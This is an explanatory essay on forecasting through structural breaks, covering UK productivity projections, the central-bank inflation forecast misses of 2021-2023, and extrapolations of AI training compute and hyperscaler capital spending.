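The evidence on productivity is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests, because fifteen years of quarterly forecasts contain only three five-year periods that do not overlap, and growth was low in all of them. The break in the growth rate came before the OBR's first forecast, so the test shows how well the method performs after one break. The economists who ran the test also invented the method. Still, they propose it as a check on the OBR's model, not a replacement, and the record is good enough for that purpose, since a forecaster whose five-year projections are always above those of a simple average should at least be able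 to explain why.

In September 2026 Resolution Foundation's *Revision of labour* reported that the statistics office had changed how it calculates average hours worked. In the new figures, output per hour grew about twice as fast from 2007 to 2019 as in the old ones. That growth is still low, so the forecasts of a full recovery were still wrong, but part of the OBR's apparent error came from errors in the data. The revision also lends some support to IPPR's caution.

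Revisions cause problems for robust forecasts in general. When the latest figure is surprisingly low, the forecaster should follow it if it is low because the economy has changed, but ignore it if the statisticians have made a mistake. Castle, Clements and Hendry point out that a single observation is not enough to tell these cases apart. A correction that assumes the wrong cause makes the forecast worse than no correction.

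### Detecting a break or guarding against one

All of these methods react to every surprise. The alternative is to change the forecast only after a statistical test finds a break. *Forecasting in the presence of recent structural change*, a Bank of England study by Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2010), compared the two strategies on simulated series and on about 200 British and American ones.

Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, describe a strategy that tests for a break every period. The test keeps a running total of the model's one-step forecast errors. In a stable period positive and negative errors mostly cancel, but after a level shift the total moves steadily away from zero. The limit that triggers an alarm has to allow for repeated testing, much as the sup-F threshold allows for a search over many dates. After an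 alarm the forecaster waits five periods for new data, then gradually moves from the model estimated on all the data to one estimated only on data since the alarm.

The robust strategies in this study continually give less weight to older data. A rolling window drops old observations. Exponential weighting shrinks the weight of each observation by a fixed percentage each period. Forecast averaging takes the mean of the forecasts from every possible window that ends today. The latest observation is in all of these windows and the oldest is in only one. With 100 observations, if each forecast is the simple average of its window, the latest observation gets a weight of about 5 per cent and the oldest 0.01 per cent.

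The simulated series have 150 observations and random shocks with a standard deviation of 1. The average jumps at observation 110, and the scores cover forecasts from observation 100 onwards. The table gives root mean squared errors relative to a model that uses all the data and ignores the break, so a figure below 1 is an improvement.

| Method | No jump | Jump of 0.4 | Jump of 0.8 | Jump of 1.6 |
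|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect, then switch over 20 periods | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Rolling window, 20 periods | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Rolling window, 60 periods | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Forecast averaging | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Exponential weights, slow (5% a period) | 1.04 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Exponential weights, fast (10–30% a period) | 1.25 | 1.16 | 0.97 | 0.71 |

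Detection never does worse than ignoring the break, but it does noticeably better only when the jump is well over one standard deviation. The alarm comes late, the wait that follows adds to the delay, and the old model's influence then fades slowly. The test slightly understates the benefit of detection, because scoring stops 40 periods after the jump, when the switch may have only just finished. But 40 quarters is ten years, longer than most forecasters can wait.

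Fast exponential weights are among the best methods when the jump is large, but they chase noise, and when there is no jump they do 25 per cent worse than doing nothing. Averaging over windows gains less from large jumps but is about 1 per cent worse than doing nothing in quiet times, so Eklund and her co-authors recommend it as a default, though they say no method is best everywhere. Averaging over windows also performed best on the real British series, where breaks were relatively common. They also cite a study by Todd Clark and Michael McCracken in which averaging across models was among the most accurate approaches, and fixed rolling windows and exponential weights were among the least accurate.

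The study finds that discounting old data works better than waiting for a test to detect a break. It leaves out intercept correction and differencing, on the grounds that a forecaster normally has a model worth keeping, so it doesn't show whether averaging forecasts over different estimation windows would have beaten the smoothed random walk on British productivity.

The two strategies can also be combined. If a model extrapolates a straight line and the slope falls by d, its forecasts miss by d, then 2d, then 3d. Adding the last miss to the next forecast still leaves an error of d every time. Castle, Doornik and Hendry, in *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend*, therefore treat a run of growing misses on the same side as a sign that the trend has changed. They first correct the forecasts for these misses, then switch to an estimate of the new trend once there are enough data for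 one.

How strongly to discount the past depends on whether changes last. Eklund and her co-authors prove this for a series whose average moves at random dates. Suppose it moves in one period out of ten, the moves are permanent and typically as large as the shocks, and the record is 300 periods long. By their formulas, the average of the whole record has a root mean squared error of 3.3, compared with 1.3 for the average of the last 20 periods. As the record grows without limit, weights that decline exponentially with age do best.

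The ranking of methods changes if each move instead sets a new average drawn from around a fixed centre. Past moves then cancel out in a long record, so the full-sample average does as well as a rolling window or forecast averaging, and exponential weights do worse than all three. The OBR's forecasts make sense if British productivity growth behaves this way, with 2 per cent as the centre and a bad decade as one draw among many. Its 2018 appeal to two and a half centuries of rises and falls is an argument for this view. Even if the view is right, the centre is no guide to the next five years, because the average stays where it is until the next move.

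## The inflation surge of 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 the Bank of England forecast that British inflation would peak at 4 per cent that winter and return towards its 2 per cent target by the end of 2023. Inflation reached 10.8 per cent in the last quarter of 2022, according to the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026). The US Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank (ECB) and the IMF made similar mistakes. Their forecasts, like those of British productivity, repeatedly showed a return to an old average. But inflation fell most of the way back within two years, so a forecaster who had predicted in 2022 that it would stay high would also have been wrong.

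### The lesson of the 1970s

Inflation models had already failed once. In the 1950s and 1960s inflation tended to be higher in years of low unemployment, a relation economists call the Phillips curve. Many took this to mean that a government could get more jobs by accepting a little more inflation. But in the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together. In 1975 US unemployment averaged 8.5 per cent while consumer prices rose by 9 per cent.

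In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that people base their decisions partly on the policies they expect, so equations like the Phillips curve tend to fail once governments act on them. Berg and Pattillo later applied this argument, now called the Lucas critique, to crisis warnings.

Suppose that inflation equals expected inflation plus half a point for every point by which unemployment is below 5 per cent. As long as inflation averages 2 per cent, people expect 2, and a researcher will find that this equation fits well:

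inflation = 4.5 − 0.5 × unemployment

A government now pushes unemployment down to 3 per cent and keeps it there. In the first year inflation is 3 per cent, as the equation predicts. People then expect 3 per cent, so inflation rises to 4 per cent the next year and 5 per cent the year after. The equation fails after the first year because 2 points of its 4.5 constant were the public's expectation of 2 per cent inflation, and the new policy raised that expectation.

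Central banks concluded that they had to keep inflation expectations low, and from 1990 many adopted inflation targets, usually around 2 per cent. Inflation became more stable, but Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian showed in 2001 that for fifteen years no version of the Phillips curve had forecast US inflation more accurately than a no-change rule, which assumes that inflation over the next year will equal inflation over the past year. Successful policy may be part of the reason, because if a central bank raises interest rates whenever it expects inflation, most of the inflation that remains is unexpected.

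In 2007 James Stock and Mark Watson proposed a model that fits both the turbulent and the calm decades. Inflation is the sum of a trend and temporary noise, and the trend drifts at random:

inflation(t) = trend(t) + noise(t)

trend(t) = trend(t−1) + change(t)

The typical sizes of the noise and of the trend's changes also vary over time. Stock and Watson found that the US trend moved a lot in the 1970s and much less after the mid-1980s. The forecast for any future date is the current estimate of the trend, and each new inflation figure moves that estimate part of the way towards itself. The estimate moves 62 per cent of the way if trend changes are typically as large as the noise, and 22 per cent if they are a quarter as large. When inflation jumps from 2 per cent to 5, the forecast therefore rises to 3.9 per cent in the first case and 2.7 in the second. Three decades of calm data implied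 a small response in early 2021.

### Forecasts against outcomes

The table shows successive forecasts of inflation for 2022. The Federal Reserve's figures are its policymakers' median projections for inflation over the four quarters to the end of the year, and the ECB's are staff projections of average inflation during the year.

| Forecast made in | Federal Reserve | ECB |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 1.9% | 1.1% |
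| March 2021 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| June 2021 | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| September 2021 | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| December 2021 | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| March 2022 | 4.3% | 5.1% |
| June 2022 | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| September 2022 | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| December 2022 | 5.6% | 8.4% |
| Outcome | just under 6% | 8.4% |

Throughout 2021 the Federal Reserve's policymakers repeatedly raised their inflation forecast for that year but barely changed their forecast for 2022. In December they expected inflation of 5.3 per cent for 2021 and 2.6 per cent for 2022. ECB staff expected euro-area inflation of 1.8 per cent in both 2023 and 2024, but it was 5.4 per cent in 2023 and 2.4 per cent in 2024.

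In January 2022 the IMF still thought that inflation had peaked at 5 to 6 per cent, according to Market News' *IMF Still Sees Inflation Subsiding, But Forecast Misses Stand Out*. It later forecast peaks of about 8 per cent in advanced economies and 11 per cent in emerging ones. Koch and Noureldin (2023), two IMF economists, calculate in *How We Missed the Inflation Surge* that the IMF's start-of-year forecasts were too low by a world average of 1.7 points for 2021 and 3.2 points for 2022. The 2022 figure is based on the IMF's October 2022 estimate of inflation. From 2010 to 2019 the average error had been −0.1 points.

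Once inflation was falling, some forecasts were too high. In June 2023 the Federal Reserve's median projection for year-end inflation excluding food and energy was 3.9 per cent, but the actual figure was 3.2 per cent, according to a commentary in Addis Fortune.

Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting at its request. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) compared six central banks' forecasts of inflation one year ahead. From 2015 to 2019, their root mean squared errors ranged from 0.4 to 1.0 percentage points. From the second quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2023, they ranged from 3.1 at the Bank of Canada to 5.0 at the Swedish central bank, and the Bank of England's was 4.6.

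On the official British figures, a no-change forecast would have had an error of about 4.7 over the same quarters, almost the same as the Bank's. It would then have done much worse, overshooting by more than 6 points in each of the next three quarters, because it carried the peak forward a year while inflation fell. Robust forecasts that follow the latest data closely share this weakness when a shift turns out to be temporary.

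### Dividing up the error

The ECB's first review of its errors, *What explains recent errors in the inflation projections* (Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues, 2022), attributes them mainly to energy. It traces about three-quarters of the recent errors to the assumptions behind the projections. ECB staff base their oil price assumptions on futures prices, at which traders agree today to buy oil later, rather than on their own forecasts. At the end of 2021 wholesale gas prices were 540 per cent higher than a year before, and electricity prices 390 per cent higher. Both increases were about four times the previous record since 2005. The staff underestimated inflation in the next quarter by 2.0 percentage points, their largest one-quarter-ahead error since the projections began in 1998. Errors in such assumptions accounted for 1.6 points of it.

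Bank of England staff broke down the largest error in the August 2021 forecast of British inflation, which was 8.2 percentage points for the end of 2022. Putting actual energy prices into a newer version of their model accounted for about 4 points. Trading partners' export prices also rose more than expected, which would have added nearly 1 point if British companies had passed on the cost at the usual pace. They passed it on faster and more fully, which may have added another 2 points, possibly because raising prices is easier when nearly all competitors face the same cost.

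About 5 points of the forecast error came from wrong inputs, and perhaps 2 from a relation that had changed. The remaining point understates the other errors, because the Bank also raised its interest rate by 5.15 points when markets had expected 0.45, which held inflation down.

Demand and supply were more important for inflation outside food and energy, which was already well above forecast in 2021, before Russia invaded Ukraine. Koch and Noureldin looked for what the countries with the largest errors had in common. They found four factors:

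- Output recovered faster than expected.
- Strong demand put pressure on supply chains.
- Spending shifted from services to goods.
- Companies had many vacancies for each unemployed worker.

Where growth in 2021 was one point above forecast, core inflation was 0.4 points above forecast. The relation estimated on data from 2000 to 2019 implied only 0.15 points. By 2022 the estimate had fallen to 0.26 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from the earlier 0.15. A shortage of workers and parts therefore seems to have steepened the Phillips curve temporarily.

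Energy prices do not explain why inflation then stayed high. Wholesale gas prices fell faster than the Bank of England had assumed, which should have made its forecasts too high. Yet the two-year-ahead forecasts it made from August 2021 onward were on average nearly 2 points too low for inflation and nearly 3 too low for wages. Bank staff think that higher prices led workers to expect more inflation and ask for more pay. In a model that Bernanke built with Olivier Blanchard, applied to Britain, this effect was nearly 1 point in late 2023. The staff also think wage bargaining may have changed for good. If so, the Lucas critique applies again, because people who have lived through high inflation may respond to prices differently.

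The share of the error that comes from the assumptions also depends on the period and the method. *The empirical performance of ECB/Eurosystem staff inflation projections since 2000* (Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues, 2024) recalculated the ECB's projections from 2012 to early 2024 as if the staff had known the actual values of the variables they made assumptions about. Meese and Rogoff gave exchange rate models a similar advantage. The root mean squared error of the ECB's projections fell by 29 per cent one year ahead and by 40 per cent two years ahead, so most of the error remained. But the exercise left out gas prices, which were a large source of error after 2021.

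### Could anyone have known?

Bernanke concluded that unusually large forecasting errors by the Bank of England were "probably inevitable" given the shocks. Forecasters with different staff and models made errors of similar size, and the Bank's errors one year ahead had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the average private forecaster. Financial market prices had not predicted the rise in energy prices either. Bank staff also compared their record from 2015 to 2025 with simple statistical models. One year ahead, the models' errors were 10 to 20 per cent larger than the Bank's, and two or three years ahead they were about the same.

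This is a strong defence of the 8-point miss, since nobody in August 2021 could have been expected to put a war into a central forecast. It is weaker for the errors before and after. When forecasters all make the same mistake, the shock may have been unforeseeable, but they may also have shared a wrong assumption. Nearly all forecasters expected inflation to return quickly to target. Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review* attributes the Bank's early view that the surge was temporary to too much confidence that the public would keep expecting low inflation. Bernanke advised the Bank to stop building that belief into its models.

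A test of how forecasters revise their figures gives some support to the critics. For each country, Koch and Noureldin estimated

forecast error = α + β × latest revision of the forecast

If forecasters use new information fully, β is zero, because their revisions don't predict their later errors. If β is 0.5, a forecaster who has just raised the forecast by 1 point should have raised it by 1.5 points. The estimated β was positive and statistically significant for 21 of 54 countries, and countries with a higher β had larger forecast errors during the surge.

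A series of shocks in the same direction can produce this pattern even if every revision was sensible. Chahad and colleagues found sluggish revisions at the ECB too, but for forecasts two or more quarters ahead the sluggishness disappeared once they corrected the assumptions. However, they also found that ECB staff consistently overestimated core inflation from 2013 to the first half of 2021 and then underestimated it. The error in the one-year-ahead forecast changed sign only three times in about fifty quarters. The shocks of 2021 cannot explain the first eight years of these errors. Forecasts pulled too strongly towards the inflation target would explain both the overestimates and the underestimates, because they would be too high when inflation was low and too low when it was high.

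Before inflation surged, governments had announced enormous spending to support their economies, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, warned in February 2021 that the American stimulus might cause inflation of a kind not seen for a generation. Koch and Noureldin found that in advanced economies, an extra 10 per cent of GDP in stimulus was associated with a core inflation forecast error 0.7 percentage points larger. The result disappears without Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. Stimulus did not predict the errors in growth forecasts, so forecasters seem to have judged its effect on demand about right but overestimated how much companies could supply.

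Bernanke found that the most serious problems were in the Bank's forecasting tools, including out-of-date software and a main economic model with significant shortcomings. He also warned that the Bank could be slow to recognize structural changes in the economy because staff started each forecast from the previous one, made small adjustments, and used judgement to cover up faults in the models. He recommended that staff regularly report significant forecast errors and their causes, and the Bank's evaluation report is one result.

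### What to do with the data from 2020

While inflation was rising, modellers also had to decide how to treat the pandemic months. US unemployment rose from 4.4 per cent in March 2020 to nearly 15 per cent in April. The usual estimation method minimizes squared errors, which gives extreme months a very large influence. If 200 ordinary months have shocks of typical size 1 and one month has a shock of 30, that month contributes 900 to the sum of squares and the others together contribute about 200, so the estimates mostly describe that one month.

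Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri kept the pandemic months in the estimation but allowed for larger shocks in them. Their model estimates how much larger the shocks were in each of the first three months and how quickly the extra size faded afterwards. A month whose shocks are ten times the usual size gets a hundredth of the usual weight. Frank Schorfheide and Dongho Song instead left a few months out of the estimation.

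Leaving the pandemic months out and giving them a weight of a hundredth produce similar coefficients, since a hundredth is nearly zero, but the two methods differ in how uncertain their forecasts are. Suppose shocks are ten times their usual size in one month and the excess halves every month. Shocks are then 5.5 times their usual size the next month and 3.25 times the month after. A model estimated without the pandemic months gives the normal forecast range for both months. Lenza and Primiceri conclude that leaving the months out may be acceptable for estimating coefficients but vastly understates uncertainty in forecasts.

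Schorfheide and Song tested their model in real time on eleven US series. It did badly for the second quarter of 2020, but after that its forecasts were about as accurate as the median professional forecast. Leaving the months out therefore worked well enough for someone who needs only a central path. Neither method could have predicted the surge, because both assume that the relations between the series stayed the same and only the shocks grew. The steeper Phillips curve and the faster rise in British prices suggest that some relations changed for a while.

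Forecasters face the same choice when they score their forecasts. The Bank of England's root mean squared error for GDP growth one year ahead was 5.1 percentage points for 2015 to 2025, but 0.5 for 2015 to 2019 and 1.5 for 2022 to 2025. The pandemic dominates the first figure, so Bank staff exclude the pandemic from most of their GDP scores.

### From one path to several

A scenario is a forecast based on a stated assumption, such as gas prices staying at their peak. Bernanke recommended that the Bank publish selected scenarios beside its central forecast, give that forecast less prominence, and drop its fan charts, which show shaded bands of probability around the central path.

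Part of the case for scenarios is that the Bank's central path shows the most likely outcome, which can differ from the average one. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that inflation will be 2 per cent and a 20 per cent chance that a war will cut off gas supplies and push it to 7 per cent. The most likely figure is 2 per cent and the average is 3 per cent. A forecaster who always publishes 2 per cent in these conditions will be right about 80 per cent of the time and 5 percentage points too low the rest. The errors will look biased even though the forecaster judged the odds correctly, and readers will not have been told that inflation could reach 7 per cent.

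The Bank of England now describes its central projection as a reasonable baseline that a majority of its interest rate committee accepts. In April 2026, when war in the Middle East had made energy prices highly uncertain, it published three scenarios and no central forecast, as Taylor (2026), a member of the committee, noted in *Central reservations*. In the mildest scenario, inflation peaked at a little over 3.5 per cent at the end of 2026, according to Reuters (2026). The Bank's *Monetary Policy Report July 2026* (2026) included both a central projection and scenarios. In June and September, the ECB kept its baseline and added milder, adverse and severe paths for oil and gas prices, as its chief economist, Lane (2026), showed in the slides *Outlook for the euro area economy*.

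There is little evidence that this helps. The best example comes from August 2022, when the Bank's central forecast assumed that gas prices would stay near their record. The Bank also worked out a scenario in which they fell as futures prices implied. The scenario was closer to what happened, and from November the Bank used futures prices for its central forecast. Gas prices then fell even faster than futures prices had implied.

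The ECB did less well that year. In March 2022, just after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, its staff published an adverse and a severe scenario. The severe one had inflation at 7.1 per cent in 2022 and 2.7 per cent in 2023, but actual inflation was 8.4 and 5.4 per cent. The scenarios varied the size of the shock, but all of them assumed that inflation would quickly return to around 2 per cent, by 2024.

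Scenarios also cover only the risks somebody has thought of. In February 2026 the Bank of England expected inflation to fall to around its target from April, and its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) singled out two risks, persistent inflation and weak demand. Within three months, a war caused an energy shock that upset the forecast. According to Lane's figures, ECB staff raised their forecast for growth in competitors' export prices in 2026 from 1.6 per cent in December 2025 to 7.0 per cent in September 2026.

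Lower forecast errors since 2022 do not prove that the reforms work. Chahad, Martínez Hernández and colleagues (2024) report in *An update on the accuracy of recent Eurosystem/ECB staff projections* that the ECB's errors in short-term inflation forecasts were already close to their pre-pandemic level by early 2024. By then energy markets had calmed down, but the Bank of England had not yet changed how it publishes forecasts.

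A scenario without a probability is also hard to score, because almost any outcome will lie near one of three paths. In *Looking beyond the baseline*, a post on the ECB's blog, Zimic (2026) argues for combining scenarios to assess risks. If a central bank gave each scenario a probability when combining them, outsiders could check over the years whether those with a 20 per cent chance came true about one time in five.

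## Computing power and spending for AI

Companies train an AI model by running text, images or practice problems through it and adjusting its parameters after each batch. Training compute is the total number of calculations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Training compute has grown four- or fivefold a year for over a decade. Its forecasters have an advantage over currency forecasters because companies must order the chips, buildings and power for a large training run months or years ahead.

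### Counting calculations

*AI and Compute* (OpenAI, 2018) describes two ways to estimate training compute. The first counts the calculations. AlexNet, an image recognition system from 2012, needed about 4.5 billion floating-point operations (FLOP) to learn from one picture, and it went through 1.2 million pictures 90 times, for a total of 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The second multiplies the chips' combined top speed by the training time and by the share of that speed they reach in practice, usually about a third. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two chips, which gives 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

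OpenAI found that the two methods often agree quite well, though it aimed only for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three. Companies now publish much less, so outsiders have to guess more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, estimates that training Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but labels the figure "speculative" because it rests mainly on comparisons with other models.

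At fivefold annual growth, a threefold error equals about eight months of progress, which matters much more in a two-year forecast than in a ten-year one, where it makes little difference. Using only models released between February 2022 and May 2024, Epoch AI estimated growth of 4.4 times a year, with a 90 per cent range from 1.5 to 11.8.

### A trend that ended on publication

OpenAI's 2018 analysis of 15 systems found that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than tenfold growth a year. OpenAI warned that past trends could not show how long this would last. But it noted that the largest runs used hardware worth only a few million dollars, and it thought the trend could continue for several more years.

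The trend stopped almost at once. Alex Lyzhov pointed out in 2021, in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, that compute for the largest runs had not doubled in three years, although the trend implied about ten doublings. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program of 2017.

The table shows how much training compute different methods would have forecast for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Epoch AI estimates that training the model took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

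| Starting point | Assumed growth | Forecast for GPT-4 (FLOP) | Forecast ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | Doubling every 3.4 months | 1 × 10²⁹ | over 5,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | None | 2 × 10²³ | 0.01 |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 3.2 times a year | 8 × 10²⁴ | 0.4 |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 6.9 times a year | 7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 |

The no-change forecast was a hundred times too low, but it was closer than the forecast from the published trend. The last two growth rates are Epoch AI's estimates from data up to June 2020, one for all notable models and one for the largest. A forecaster in 2020 could have defended either rate, so the forecast should have covered a ninefold range.

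### Which changes were real

Later estimates of compute growth were slower than OpenAI's, but an actual slowdown explains only part of the difference. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected data on 123 systems and found that compute had doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and every 6 months since. Over the years OpenAI studied, their data show a doubling time of 3.7 months, so OpenAI's estimate was about right for its period. Its mistake was extrapolating from a short period that ended with two exceptionally large runs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero.

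Sevilla and colleagues preferred to see two trends, with the training compute of a separate group of very large models doubling every 10 months. They admit that they chose this group, which had only 16 models, by intuition and justified the choice afterwards.

In 2024 Epoch AI replaced that grouping with the ten largest models at any given time and tested formally for a break in the trend. It compared constant growth with a trend that bends once, using a score that rewards close fit and penalizes extra parameters. For the ten largest models, the bent trend scored better in all 1,000 random resamplings of the data, but for all notable models it did so in only 42 per cent. Growth among the ten largest slowed to 4.2 times a year around 2018, though the plausible dates run from October 2016 to August 2019. If the two AlphaGo programs stay in the data, the later rate is 3.3 times a year.

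There is good evidence for two real changes in the growth rate of training compute, an acceleration around 2010 and a slowdown among the largest models around 2018. The training compute of the largest language models grew about tenfold a year on average between 2017 and 2024, but only about fivefold a year after mid-2020. Language models had started far behind other AI systems, and Epoch AI thinks their growth slowed because they had caught up, so this may not be a third change in the overall trend.

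A change in the list of models can also look like a break. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) calculates that the median training compute of notable models rose 48-fold in 2024 and only 1.35-fold in 2025. The median depends on how many small models are on the list, so these figures are weak evidence of how much the largest training runs grew.

Epoch AI recommended in May 2024 that forecasters assume training compute would grow four to five times a year. The largest training run it then knew of was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023. That rate implied a run of 4.5 to 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10²⁶. The forecast succeeded out of sample, although the evidence is one model and a rough estimate of its compute.

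The newest figure, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* page as updated in November 2026, is fivefold growth a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. The page also puts total growth since 2020 at about 10,000-fold, which at that rate would take 5.7 years and end in the autumn of 2025. The estimate may therefore contain little information about 2026, and it would not show a recent change in the growth rate.

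### The warning about cost

*AI and Compute*, a 2022 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined how long the computing power used in the largest AI training runs could keep doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, by the end of 2025 a single run would need every chip in every data centre for three years. If the price of computing also stayed the same, the largest run would cost more than US GDP by June 2026.

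These dates barely depend on the assumptions. When growth is more than tenfold a year, underestimating the chip supply by a factor of ten moves the date by only about a year. If the price of computing halves every two years, the cost limit arrives 11 months later. Limits on chips and spending are therefore a very strong argument against such a fast trend continuing.

CSET was right that the trend could not last, and it suspected that the slowdown had already begun because GPT-3 was below the trend line. It expected the trend to "slow rather than end abruptly", which is roughly what happened. But it also concluded that future progress would depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute, and compute kept growing about fivefold a year. Forecasters can show that a growth rate cannot last without knowing which lower rate will replace it. CSET estimated that a future GPT-4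 would take about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on the number of calculations a model of a given size needs. That was only twice Epoch AI's later figure.

### Two alarms

In November 2024, news outlets reported that the leading companies' next models were improving less than the companies had hoped. Many commentators concluded that scaling, the practice of improving models by making them larger, had reached its limit. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the poor reception of OpenAI's very large GPT-4.5 in February 2025 seemed to confirm this. Each earlier GPT model had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, but GPT-5, released that summer, ended the pattern. Continuing it would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP for the initial training.

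The alarm was right about one company's initial training runs but wrong about compute. Grok 4, released a month before GPT-5, used ten times the compute of Gemini Ultra. A forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, argues that models both notably larger than GPT-4 and otherwise fully up to date appeared only in late 2025. If so, the best models stopped growing in size for more than two years before growth resumed.

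In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model nearly as good as the best American ones. R1 was built on an earlier model whose final training run had reportedly cost under $6 million. On 27 January shares in Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, fell 17 per cent, apparently because investors feared that AI would need far fewer chips.

R1 was weak evidence for that. Its underlying model took roughly 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI, tens of times less than the largest runs, and its success had no direct bearing on how large those would become. The cost of a final run also excludes earlier experiments, and Futurum Group's *AI Capex 2026* calls some of the low-cost claims misleading. Cheaper computing can even raise total spending if people use much more of it. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes it in AI. Nvidia's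 shares were back above their old price by the summer, and the largest buyers of chips spent over 70 per cent more in 2025 than in 2024.

The 17 per cent fall in Nvidia's shares was not necessarily a mistake. It was about right if investors thought there was a one in five chance that the company would lose most of its future profits. The good outcome doesn't prove them wrong because, as with the Swiss franc, one event cannot show what the odds were.

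### Analysts' forecasts of spending

Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle supply most of the money. These companies, which analysts call hyperscalers, publish their capital spending every quarter, so the forecasts are easy to check. Consensus estimates at the start of both 2024 and 2025 implied growth of roughly 20 per cent, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). The table applies that rate to the spending totals in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* and compares the result with a simple robust forecast, which repeats the previous year's growth rate. For 2026, the table uses the analysts' consensus from December 2025.

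| Year | Outcome, $ billion | Analysts | Last year's growth repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 241 | 185 | 149 |
| 2025 | 416 | 289 | 377 |
| 2026 | 777 (estimate) | 527 | 718 |

Spending had fallen slightly in 2023, so the robust forecast missed the acceleration of 2024 and was 38 per cent too low. Its errors then fell to 9 and 8 per cent. The analysts did better in 2024, with an error of 23 per cent, but their errors then grew to 30 and 32 per cent. Each year they wrongly expected growth to return to its old rate, as the forecasters of British productivity had.

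In December 2025 analysts expected annual growth in spending to slow to 25 per cent by the end of 2026. A Goldman Sachs team wrote in January that spending would beat the consensus but its growth would begin to slow (Fortune, 2026). In the third quarter Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent 84 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

Extrapolating a simple trend did better. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* found that hyperscaler capital spending was growing 70 per cent a year and extrapolated it to $770 billion for 2026, more than companies or analysts then expected. Its projection for the first quarter was $155.1 billion, and actual spending was $156.1 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Goldman Sachs's comparison with earlier investment booms was also useful. It suggested that spending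 in 2026 could exceed the consensus by as much as $200 billion, for a total of $727 billion.

Companies' own spending plans have also been cautious. In January, the four companies that Fitzgerald tracks planned to spend about $640 billion. By October, they planned to spend $720 to $740 billion. Microsoft's latest plan was $5 billion lower than its July plan, but only because suppliers delivered capacity late.

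Analysts' consensus forecast for spending is now about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then flat until 2030. They have expected a slowdown too early three times in a row, which gives reason to doubt their timing, but a slowdown could still happen.

### Seeing capacity in advance

Spending becomes computing power at a fairly predictable rate. If spending grows by 70 per cent a year and a dollar buys 49 per cent more performance each year, new computing power should grow by a factor of about 2.5 a year (1.70 × 1.49). Epoch AI's direct estimate from chip sales since 2024 is also 2.5.

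Much of this growth is visible before it happens. Epoch AI estimates the delay between planning and use for each step:

| What a company must do | Typical delay |
|---|---|
| Rent chips | almost none |
| Buy tens of thousands of chips | half a year |
| Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

The RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) counts compute trends among the inputs that have real predictive value.

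Compute meets the six conditions that Castle, Fawcett and Hendry set for forecasting a break much better than currencies do. The causes of a change in compute come before it, and forecasters can use information about them from company accounts, contracts and building sites. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expected Colossus 2, a site in Memphis, to more than double the existing record by the end of 2026. By November it was the largest known data centre, with computing power equivalent to 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, five times the record of June 2025.

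Forecasters have only some of the information they need when they need it. They can see a building, but not which model a company will train in it. Plans also change. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, and it now expects most of a larger version by January 2028.

Choosing a model is even harder because extrapolating a trend and analyzing its causes can give different forecasts. Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that compute growth would probably slow soon, because each tenfold increase adds about a year to lead times and investors want to see returns before they commit more. OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030 if the trend continued, but around 2035 after allowing for the longer lead times.

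OpenAI's spending has so far accelerated instead. It was growing 2.2-fold a year when Epoch AI made the forecast, but OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 figure. The forecast could still prove right, because it allowed training compute to keep growing fivefold for another one or two years.

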